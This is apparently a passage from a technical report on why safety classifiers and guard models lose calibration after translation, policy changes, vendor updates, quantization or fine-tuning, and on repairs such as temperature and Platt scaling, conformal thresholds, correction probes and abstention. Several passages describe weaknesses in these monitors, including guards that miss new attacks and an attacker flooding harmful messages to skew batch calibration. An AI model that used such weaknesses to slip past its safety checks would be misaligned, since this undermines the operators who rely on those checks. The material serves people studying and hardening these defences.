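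Across all tasks, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Swahili was the worst case on these tasks, with overconfidence growing by 11.6 points.

Du and colleagues also set a threshold for each model so that the English answers above it were 95% accurate. In Tamil, the answers above the same threshold were 90.0% accurate, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. A new threshold would only partly fix this, because the scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, with a ROC-AUC of 85.3 compared with 89.5 in English.

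The loss depended heavily on the base model. Eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while thirteen built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. The two groups were nearly equal in German and Spanish. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard, makes the related point that a guard can have a strong English F1 and still fail in other languages because its training never exercised the decision boundary in those languages.

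Operators could check this by having a language model translate their English test set, but the translated set is likely to make a guard look safer in Tamil than it is. Du and colleagues compared machine and human translations of the same items on two benchmarks, and models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. In Tamil reading comprehension, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with machine translations.

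### A different policy

When a new policy changes which messages count as unsafe, the classifier still scores them by the old one. For example, if an operator forbids requests for copyrighted song lyrics, a classifier trained to treat these requests as harmless may still give them an unsafe probability of 0.02. That score was well calibrated under the old policy, but the requests now count as unsafe, so the probability should be close to 1.

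Moving the threshold helps only if the new policy is a stricter or looser version of the old one and so ranks messages in the same order. Lowering it to 0.02 to catch the lyrics would also block many ordinary messages with similar scores. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that existing moderation models became substantially less accurate when the required strictness changed, even with a threshold tuned for each level. Retraining or re-prompting a guard for the new policy modifies it further and has its own effect on the scores.

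Policy differences also affect published results. Liu and colleagues compared only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because the guards and datasets divide harm into different categories, but what counts as "unsafe" still differs between them. HarmBench includes copyright violations and misinformation as harms, but NVIDIA's safety categories, which its Aegis guards follow, don't name either. When Aegis labels such a request safe, it may be applying its own policy correctly, so some of its ECE of more than 50% on HarmBench's plain requests could come from this difference in policy.

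*GuardNet* (2026) reports that the small classifier protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's list of behaviours, which it had never seen. However, protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, while the JailbreakBench list consists of plain requests, half of them harmful. The classifier may have failed because it was never trained to detect harmful requests, rather than because the data was new.

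### When a modified classifier meets new inputs

A modification can leave every score on familiar data unchanged and still alter the scores on new data. Suppose a probe's sum depends on two features, a telltale word and a harmful intention. In the test set, unsafe messages have both features and safe messages have neither. The original probe adds 1 for the word and 3 for the intention, then subtracts 2. After retraining, it adds 3 for the word and 1 for the intention, and still subtracts 2.

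| Message | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe message (word and intention) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Familiar safe message (neither) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New attack without the word | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Harmless message with the word | 0.27 | 0.73 |

ECE, ROC-AUC and the false positive rate on the test set are the same before and after retraining, because no example in that set distinguishes the two versions. On new messages, the retrained probe gets both cases wrong.

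Quantization can cause a similar problem, because it mostly flips close decisions, and unfamiliar messages tend to produce more close decisions. With Laya, the model for routing and sentiment, 4-bit rounding in small groups changed decisions about four times as often on unfamiliar questions as on mostly familiar items.

No published experiment seems to have compared a safety classifier's calibration on familiar and shifted inputs after quantization. The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Pham and colleagues, whose training improved calibration on agent transcripts but hardly changed it on ordinary prompts and responses. A test using only ordinary prompts and responses would have missed that improvement, and it could miss damage just as easily.

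David and Fomin give an example of damage that an operator would miss by checking only the average score. As a control, they appended an instruction that told Llama-3.1-8B only to read the message carefully. The probe's average ROC-AUC over nine unseen attack datasets fell by only 0.4 points, because gains on other datasets largely offset a drop from 83 to 63 on one called mosscap.

Du and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on English data affects a model's performance in other languages, though their striking results are not on safety tasks. They added English examples of four new tasks to the training data of a Qwen3.8 model. On judging whether a document answers a query, the model's accuracy changed by no more than 3 points in English but fell from 93.7% to 67.0% in Tamil. The same training raised its Tamil accuracy in mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%. Since English data doesn't always harm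 performance in other languages, the operator has to check each task.

Heavier updates also did more damage in languages other than English. When Du and colleagues trained all of Qwen3.8's weights at ten times the best learning rate, accuracy in English dropped from 86.5% to 81.2%, and the gap between English and Tamil widened from 14.5 to 24.2 points. Average ECE in the 13 other languages rose from 10.1% to 14.6%. These are single runs, but the differences in accuracy are well above the variation the team measured between repeated runs.

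## What happened when deployed classifiers were updated?

Many websites send each user comment to a vendor's classifier and compare the returned score with a threshold in their own settings. When the vendor updates the classifier, the threshold stays the same. The comment system Coral applies a default threshold of 0.8 to scores from Google's Perspective API, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Coral warns the commenter if a comment scores above 0.8, and holds the revised comment for a moderator if it still scores too high. Discourse, a forum software company, advises that a threshold above 0.9 should flag only highly toxic posts, but adds that this depends on the model behind the score.

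### Perspective's scores in 2020 and 2023

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to score comments for toxicity, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw built it for human comments, but researchers also used it as a safety classifier for language models. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that evaluated language models with it. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a change log, so customers could not stay on an old version and often could not tell when the classifier had changed.

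*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) provides the best record of what these updates did. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the texts in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. Those researchers had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

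| Toxicity score of the whole sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A website with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged half as many of these sentences as before, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged about a fifth as many. Among the prompts alone, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the reduction calculated from these counts is 46%.

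Perspective's other scores changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the smallest average change per prompt that would turn the old distribution of scores into the new one. That change was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threats, so a customer with a threshold on threats probably saw more disruption than one with a threshold on toxicity.

The way the sentences were chosen probably exaggerates the drop. Suppose two versions of a classifier each flag 20,000 out of a million comments, and 15,000 of those are the same. A test set contains the 20,000 comments that the old version flagged and 20,000 of the 980,000 that it passed. The new version flags 15,000 of the first group but only about 100 of the second, so it seems to flag about a quarter fewer comments, even though both versions flag equally often on ordinary traffic. RealToxicityPrompts shows the same pattern,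 with around 10,000 prompts going from toxic to non-toxic and 232 going the other way.

Still, selection can't explain everything. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. They took the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 outputs, then averaged these scores over all prompts. This average fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, even though nobody had selected the outputs by score. The UDDIA paper was only a few months old, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change.

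### Were the new scores better?

The prompts whose scores changed most suggest that Jigsaw fixed some obvious mistakes. In the appendix, Pozzobon and colleagues list the ten largest changes in each direction. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with swear words or insults that the old version had scored low. But the score for a harmless remark about animated shorts rose from 0.14 to 0.60, presumably because it included a vulgar word for "lots". These extreme cases are weak evidence about the other 99,000 prompts.

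Jigsaw changed more than the scale of the scores. One prompt's score rose from 0.10 to 0.78 while another's fell from 0.78 to 0.02, which reversed their order. Rescaling that preserves order could not have done this, and no new threshold could have restored all of the old decisions.

Pozzobon and colleagues collected no new human labels, so it is unknown whether calibration improved. Suppose 1,000 prompts scored 0.8 in 2020 and 0.3 in 2023. The update made calibration worse on these prompts if people would call 800 of them toxic, but improved it if they would call 300 toxic. Rescoring alone can't show which is true. It also can't identify why the scores changed, since Jigsaw may have updated the classifier several times in those two and a half years and could have changed its training data, its design or both. Pozzobon and colleagues released their data, so someone could still compare the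 calibration of the two versions by having people label a sample of the prompts.

Perspective's scores were hard to read as probabilities in any version. According to Jigsaw's documentation, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, a far higher base rate than most websites have.

### A benchmark that changed its order

HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a public benchmark that adds new models over time. In its toxicity test, each model continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the continuations. HELM had scored each model when it was added, so its results mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The table ranks four of them, from least to most toxic, by the share of their continuations of toxic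 prompts that Perspective classified as toxic.

| Model | Toxic continuations, before → after | Rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% → 9.0% | 35 → 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% → 9.5% | 32 → 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% → 10.1% | 31 → 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% → 9.5% | 26 → 31 |

Rescoring, done when HELM was about six months old, changed the toxicity results of only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. Text-davinci-002 fell three places although its result did not change, because other models passed it. The models were so close together that a drop of 1.7 percentage points in toxicity moved text-curie-001 up 12 places. The least toxic models stayed near the top. The models that HELM had added most recently kept their results, as one would expect if Perspective had not changed since they were added.

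The same mixing of versions affected research on making models less toxic. The UDDIA paper compared its own scores with other methods' scores copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had before. An operator makes the same mistake by comparing this month's flag rate with last year's without checking whether the vendor has changed the classifier.

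### Updates to other commercial models

Updates have also affected services other than Perspective, although most of the evidence comes from services that are not safety classifiers. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested commercial machine-learning services on the same datasets in April 2020 and April 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in about a third of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of those changes were between one and three points, but Google's accuracy on one dataset changed by more than 20. Since the data were the same, the vendors' updates must have caused these changes.

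As with quantization, many predictions can change with little effect on accuracy. *HAPI* (2022) collected predictions from such services between 2020 and 2022. About 10% of the predictions from Amazon's sentiment analysis of film reviews changed from one test to another, while its accuracy changed by only about 1%. Confidence scores from Microsoft's speech recognition service also rose over time on three of the four datasets.

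Some operators use a general language model to moderate comments, and two studies of Reddit comments found that newer releases caught fewer violations. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), GPT-3.5's median recall fell from 63% for the March 2023 release to 40% for the June release, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. In *SLM-Mod* (2024), GPT-4o's average recall fell from 55.7% for the May 2024 release to 44.7% for the August release, while precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. The August release misjudged 2,166 comments that the May release had moderated correctly.

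Raising a threshold would have much the same effect, with fewer false alarms and more missed comments. But these models returned verdicts without scores, so there is no way to tell whether the newer releases were only less likely to flag comments or also ranked them differently. The researchers could compare releases because OpenAI had given them separate names, which Perspective's customers could not do.

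### What vendors tell their customers

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, so its remaining customers will soon need a different classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and customers could compare a new classifier's scores with these. A replacement that agrees with Perspective could still be wrong. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested possible successors on reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use themselves) and found that all of them had low agreement with human judgments.

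OpenAI has changed how it describes the scores from its free moderation service. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an older version of the documentation: "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities." In September 2024 OpenAI released a new classifier, omni-moderation. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it promised that the new scores would better represent the probability of a policy violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models".

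OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide. It calls the scores the model's confidence and says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so customers' own policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The two statements are compatible, since scores can be more consistent than before and still move enough to change decisions based on a strict threshold. But the guide leaves customers to find out when that has happened.

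Neither document gives a calibration figure, and neither does OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the closest thing the service has to a model card (a standard description of a model and its test results). It reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall, and like ROC-AUC it would stay the same if OpenAI halved every score. Red Hat's published tests of its quantized Llama Guard 4 also lack a calibration figure, giving only recall and F1.

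Customers can partly protect themselves from silent updates. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering its classifier under a single name, omni-moderation-latest, even though the model behind it may change. But OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A customer who requests it should keep the same classifier until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down all its older text-moderation models, including a numbered version, on October 27, 2025, after six months' notice.

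In the OpenAI forum thread *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a customer, adharbertwork, reported checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. The old classifier flagged about ten of them, and the new one flagged about 1,000. Another user replied that the new model's scores were on a different scale, so old thresholds would not work. That may be right, but the customer had already raised the thresholds several times and still got too many flags. The customer's software may have been reading OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag, which ignores custom thresholds. This single, unverified report can't show which classifier was more accurate.

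### Thresholds that follow the model

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, found a better arrangement for ORES, a service that scored edits for vandalism and other damage. Wikimedia's 2017 post *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* warns that a "probability" of 0.955 does not mean an edit has a 95.5% chance of being damaging. To catch 90% of damaging edits, a volunteer had to review every edit that scored above about 0.09.

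ORES therefore let users specify the result they wanted instead of choosing a threshold themselves. For example, a program could request the threshold that caught at least 75% of damaging edits while sending as few edits as possible to review (Halfaker and Geiger, *ORES*, 2019). ORES found that threshold in the model's test results. Whenever the developers released an updated model, they raised its version number. Wikipedia's software detected the new number and requested a new threshold, without anyone having to change a setting.

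The examples in the 2017 post show why this was useful. A threshold of 0.148 catches 91% of damaging edits according to the old system's statistics and 84% according to the new system's. Either a retrained model or a change in how ORES calculated the statistics could explain the difference. A program with 0.148 written into its settings would have kept using that threshold, while one that requested the threshold for 90% recall would have received 0.093.

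This only works if the vendor's test data resemble the customer's traffic. ORES had an advantage because it built separate models for individual Wikipedias, often from labels that their own editors supplied. If a vendor with thousands of different customers published the same kind of statistics, the statistics would probably fit many of those customers poorly.

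## Can the scores be recalibrated after a change?

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores after training so that they match observed frequencies. It leaves the classifier's weights alone, so it costs much less than retraining. For a classifier with two labels, most methods apply the same formula to the logit difference $d$, which is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe":

$$p' = \sigma\left(\frac{d}{T} + c\right)$$

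Dividing by $T$ makes all the scores either more extreme or less extreme, and adding $c$ moves them all in one direction. The methods differ in which of these two numbers they change and what data they use to find it. As long as $T$ is positive, a message with a higher $d$ still gets a higher score, so this kind of recalibration can't restore a ranking that a modification has damaged, though it can make the scores true probabilities again.

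### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves $c$ at zero and changes only $T$. The operator labels a set of messages, and a program searches for the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on them. Suppose a message has a logit difference of 4, which gives an unsafe probability of 0.98. At $T = 2$, the difference becomes 2 and the probability falls to 0.88. A second message with a difference of 1 goes from 0.73 to 0.62, and a third with a difference of −3 goes from 0.05 to 0.18. All three probabilities move closer to 0.5 but stay in the same order.

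A score of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no label changes at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the first message was blocked before scaling but isn't now. To keep blocking exactly the same messages, the operator has to apply the same formula to the threshold, which turns 0.9 into 0.75. Temperature scaling is useful when a person reads the scores or a program combines them, but it doesn't help a system that only compares them with a threshold.

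*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised temperature scaling in 2017 and reported that it was surprisingly effective for such a simple method. It also works well on general language models that act as moderators. Hu fitted a temperature to each of six such models and cut their ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9.0, which lowered its ECE from 36.8% to 11.8%. The model still wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, because the scaling did not change any of its labels.

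The results for guard models in *Guarding the Meaning* are more mixed. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Llama Guard 3 (8B) from 25.6% to 17.4%, but raised that of the smaller Granite Guardian, which was already well calibrated, from 4.7% to 5.6%. A guard can also have a low ECE and still classify poorly. ShieldGemma (9B) classified only 48% of the same test items correctly. A very high temperature would give every item a confidence near 0.5 and bring the guard's ECE down to about 2% without making its classifications more accurate.

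An old temperature can be wrong after a modification. Fine-tuning lowered the best temperature for Llama Guard 3 (1B) from 5.0 to 2.8. If an operator kept the old value, a logit difference of 4 would give a score of 0.69 instead of 0.80. (Quantization moved the best temperature much less in the experiment by Rasmussen and Qin.)

Temperature scaling also can't correct scores that have all moved in one direction. Suppose an update raises every logit difference by 1, so that a harmless message's logit difference goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and its score from 0.38 to 0.62. No temperature brings that score back below 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it fits a shift $c$ as well as the temperature $T$ to the labelled messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling without the shift.

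In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), a study of models that edit code, using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling raised ECE by up to 19 percentage points. Platt scaling also keeps the order of the scores unless the fitted $T$ is negative, which never happened in the 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

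### Shifting the scores without labelled messages

Two other methods find a value for $c$ without any labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed contextual calibration for GPT-3, which they had asked to sort sentences into positive and negative. When they replaced the sentence with "N/A", the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They took this as the bias of the prompt and divided each label's probability by its value for "N/A", so that an empty input would come out even. For a guard model this amounts to a shift of

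$$c = \ln\frac{p_S(\text{blank})}{p_U(\text{blank})}$$

Zhao and colleagues wanted to make GPT-3 more accurate, and they note that this is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that empty inputs mislead a model when a task involves two texts. If both the question and the answer are "N/A", the model tends to conclude that they match. Their method, batch calibration, uses the average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead:

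$$c = \ln\frac{\bar p_S}{\bar p_U}, \qquad \bar p_U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_U(x_i), \qquad \bar p_S = 1 - \bar p_U$$

Contextual calibration sets the score of a neutral input to 0.5, and batch calibration does the same for an average input. That is reasonable for film reviews but not for safety, because a blank message is safe and so is nearly all live traffic. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to every unsafe-minus-safe logit difference. A message with an unsafe probability of 0.02 then scores 0.80. If the average unsafe probability in live traffic is 0.01, batch calibration adds 4.6, and the same message scores 0.67. An attacker might also be able to manipulate batch calibration by sending many obviously harmful messages, which would raise the average and so lower the score of every other message.

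Correcting for a known change of base rate is also a shift. It is the earlier rule from Bayes' theorem, written in log odds:

$$c = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}}{1-\pi_{\text{live}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}}{1-\pi_{\text{test}}}$$

If the test set is half unsafe and traffic is 1% unsafe, $c$ is −4.6. Batch calibration would move the scores about as far in the opposite direction, because it treats the rarity of unsafe messages as a bias to remove.

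The base-rate correction assumes that the scores were calibrated on the test set, so an operator may need to apply Platt or temperature scaling on that set first. The correction also depends heavily on the estimated live base rate. A test score of 0.99 becomes 0.33 if 0.5% of live messages are unsafe, 0.50 if 1% are, and 0.67 if 2% are.

### What these methods did for guard models

Liu and colleagues compared temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on all nine of their guards. The table gives average ECE over the seven prompt datasets for the six guards that classify prompts.

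| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis (Defensive) | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis (Permissive) | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

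Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards, though by less than three percentage points each, and made WildGuard much worse. It added 5.3 to every WildGuard logit difference, which made the model label almost everything "unsafe". As a result, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench Prompt, where every item is unsafe, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where about 70% of the items are safe.

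The results on jailbreak prompts fit the same explanation. The four guards that most confidently classify a blank message as safe improved by 9 to 25 points, while the permissive Aegis, which is almost neutral on a blank message, improved by 2. The defensive Aegis classifies a blank message as unsafe, so the method lowered its scores, and its ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%. Contextual calibration therefore seems to help when a guard misses many harmful prompts and the test set contains many attacks. On ordinary traffic, raising the scores in the same way would mostly produce false alarms.

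Batch calibration left all six guards worse calibrated on prompts. The effect was worst on datasets with only one label, such as HarmBench Prompt, where it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) to 30.6%.

On responses, temperature scaling lowered ECE for eight of the nine guards and reduced it by an average of 1.4 points across all nine. MD-Judge was not overconfident initially, and its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration raised ECE for seven guards, and raised MD-Judge's to 33.3%.

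The seven-dataset average overstates the already small gains from temperature scaling on prompts, because it includes the data used for fitting. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it for all seven datasets, including XSTest. On the other six, temperature scaling lowered average ECE for three guards and raised it for the other three, and average ECE across the six guards rose very slightly.

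A temperature fitted on data similar to the test data worked much better. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data to fit new temperatures for the three Llama Guard models, then tested them on WildGuardMix.

| Guard model | Prompts: original | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix | Responses: original | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
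| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Even with suitable data, ECE on prompts stayed above 16%. One reason is that these guards make most of their mistakes in one direction. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts and flagged 2.4% of the safe ones, so about 67% of its "safe" verdicts were right, compared with 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts. A temperature high enough to correct the confidence scores for "safe" verdicts makes the scores for "unsafe" verdicts too low. Platt scaling could adjust the two differently, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

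### Setting a new threshold instead

An operator who only needs a dependable false alarm rate can leave the scores alone and choose a new threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for classifiers that screen email for phishing and spam. Their method needs only safe examples, which are easy to collect because most traffic is harmless. It compares the score $s(x)$ of a new email with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ legitimate ones:

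$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system flags the email if $p(x)$ is at most the false positive rate the operator allows. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a limit of 1%, it flags an email only if at most 19 of them score as high as it does. If new legitimate emails come from the same source as the 2,000, the expected false positive rate is at most 1%.

Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to give a phishing probability, had a false positive rate of 4.0% at a threshold meant to allow 1%. Temperature scaling did not change this rate. The new method lowered it to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. Bista and colleagues had chosen the original threshold on 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a rate so far above the target. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so the threshold probably fell on a score that many emails shared. An ordinary threshold chosen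 with more care about ties might have worked as well as the new method.

GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, and the loosest cutoff that kept the false positive rate within the 1% limit caught 56.4% of the unwanted emails. A cutoff one step looser caught 88.7% but had a false positive rate of 1.5%. The guarantee also fails when the traffic changes. A small fine-tuned classifier had a false positive rate of 2.1% when the safe examples came from one email collection and the test emails from another. Bista and colleagues therefore advise collecting fresh safe examples and resetting the threshold after any change to the model or prompt.

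### Correcting verdicts from the classifier's internals

If the ranking itself is wrong, a repair needs information that the score doesn't contain. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, look for this information in the classifier's activations. They add two small probes to an unmodified guard, one for messages it has labelled "safe" and one for messages it has labelled "unsafe". Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict disagrees with the operator's written policy. If that probability is above 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

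The method uses two probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 paired comparisons, two probes matched the policy more often than one shared probe.

The probes need examples labelled under the operator's policy. Sandoval and Topcu had GPT-5-Nano label 16,422 exchanges from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11,708 from WildGuardMix under a written policy. They used 80% of each set to train and calibrate the probes. The table shows results on the remaining 20%, averaged over ten random splits.

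| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the policy judge | Missed unsafe items now caught | Harmless items blocked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
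| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

Temperature scaling could not achieve gains this large because it never changes a label at a threshold of 0.5. The gains also depend on the activations. When the probes read only the confidence score, they caught 22% of the unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF items that Llama Guard 3 had missed, instead of 70%. Llama Guard 3 had confidently scored most of the missed items as "safe", so the scores gave the probes little evidence that the items were unsafe.

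On WildGuardMix, the corrections lowered WildGuard's agreement with the human labels by three percentage points (last column) because the probes had also learned the judge's mistakes. WildGuard's starting figure is inflated, since its training data included most of these items. The corrected systems also blocked 2.6% to 8.8% of harmless items, too many for a service that can tolerate less than 1%. Sandoval and Topcu don't report recall at a strict false positive rate.

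The method is best suited to a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their detection rate for violations of it was about 12 percentage points lower than for the rules they had been trained on. With the probes, they came within 1.8 points of their original rate on the trained rules, but a gap remained on WildGuardMix.

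Sandoval and Topcu also tested whether a small number of new labels could keep the probes working as traffic changed. They introduced ten unfamiliar categories of harm into WildGuardMix traffic, with ten runs for each category, and refitted the probes for Llama Guard 3 on up to four batches of 300 labelled items. In 79 of the 100 runs, both recall and the share of harmless items blocked were no more than five points worse than before the change. But in 35 of those 79, the new probes had no higher recall than the old ones, so the old ones would probably have met that standard too. In 13 runs, no amount of the available data was enough.

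For one of those 13, they fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 itself on 480 items. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but it blocked 7.5% of harmless items, up from 4.7%, until they refitted the probes to the fine-tuned model's activations. On a larger test set, the original guard with refitted probes also met the standard, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuning was necessary.

The method requires access to the classifier's activations, which rules out commercial services that return only a score. Both datasets contain single exchanges in English, and the changes in traffic were simulated. No one has tested the method on a quantized guard.

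### Which repair fits which damage

| Damage | Repair | Labelled data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all too extreme or too cautious | Temperature scaling | Safe and unsafe messages like those in current traffic | None |
| Scores all moved in one direction | Platt scaling, or a new threshold | Both kinds for Platt scaling; safe messages are enough for a threshold with a fixed false alarm rate | None |
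| Different base rate | Shift by the change in log odds | A random sample of live traffic, to estimate the base rate | None |
| Stricter or looser policy, same ranking | New threshold | Messages labelled under the new policy | None |
| Policy that makes different kinds of message unsafe | Correction probes, or a retrained guard | Messages labelled under the new policy | Small probes, or the whole guard |
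| Lost ranking | Correction probes, a new probe, or a retrained guard | Safe and unsafe messages, including the kinds that now fail | Small probes, or the whole guard |

In practice, a model change often damages a probe's scores in more than one way. If an update to the monitored model both shifts and reorders the scores, setting a new threshold restores the false alarm rate, but recall stays lower than before. Retraining the probe, as Duan did, should recover most of the lost recall.

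Rounding errors from quantization move scores up and down almost at random, so no formula applied to the scores can restore their original ranking. But the operator usually still has the original weights, and can often reduce these errors without labelling any data, by storing the weights at eight bits instead of four or leaving the most sensitive layers at full precision.

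## Can abstention protect a system whose scores are unreliable?

Recalibration can't restore a ranking that a modification has damaged, and retraining takes time. In the meantime, an operator can use abstention, also called selective prediction, in which the classifier decides only the items it scores with high confidence and passes the rest to a person or another model. This removes many of the classifier's low-confidence mistakes but not its high-confidence ones.

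### The price of a mistake and the price of a review

The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to trade errors against the cost of declining to decide. Suppose a mistake costs $C_E$, a review costs $C_R$, and the classifier's label is right with probability $p$. Deciding then costs $(1-p)\,C_E$ on average, so the system should decide only if that is no more than a review would cost:

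$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9.

A safety classifier that can send messages to review needs two thresholds, one for passing and one for blocking. They depend on the losses from a missed attack ($L_M$), a false alarm ($L_F$) and a review ($L_R$), and the first two are rarely equal. If $q$ is the probability that a message is unsafe, the system passes the message when $q \le L_R/L_M$, blocks it when $q \ge 1 - L_R/L_F$, and reviews it otherwise. With losses of 100 for a missed attack, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, it passes messages with $q$ at most 0.01 and blocks those with $q$ at least 0.8.

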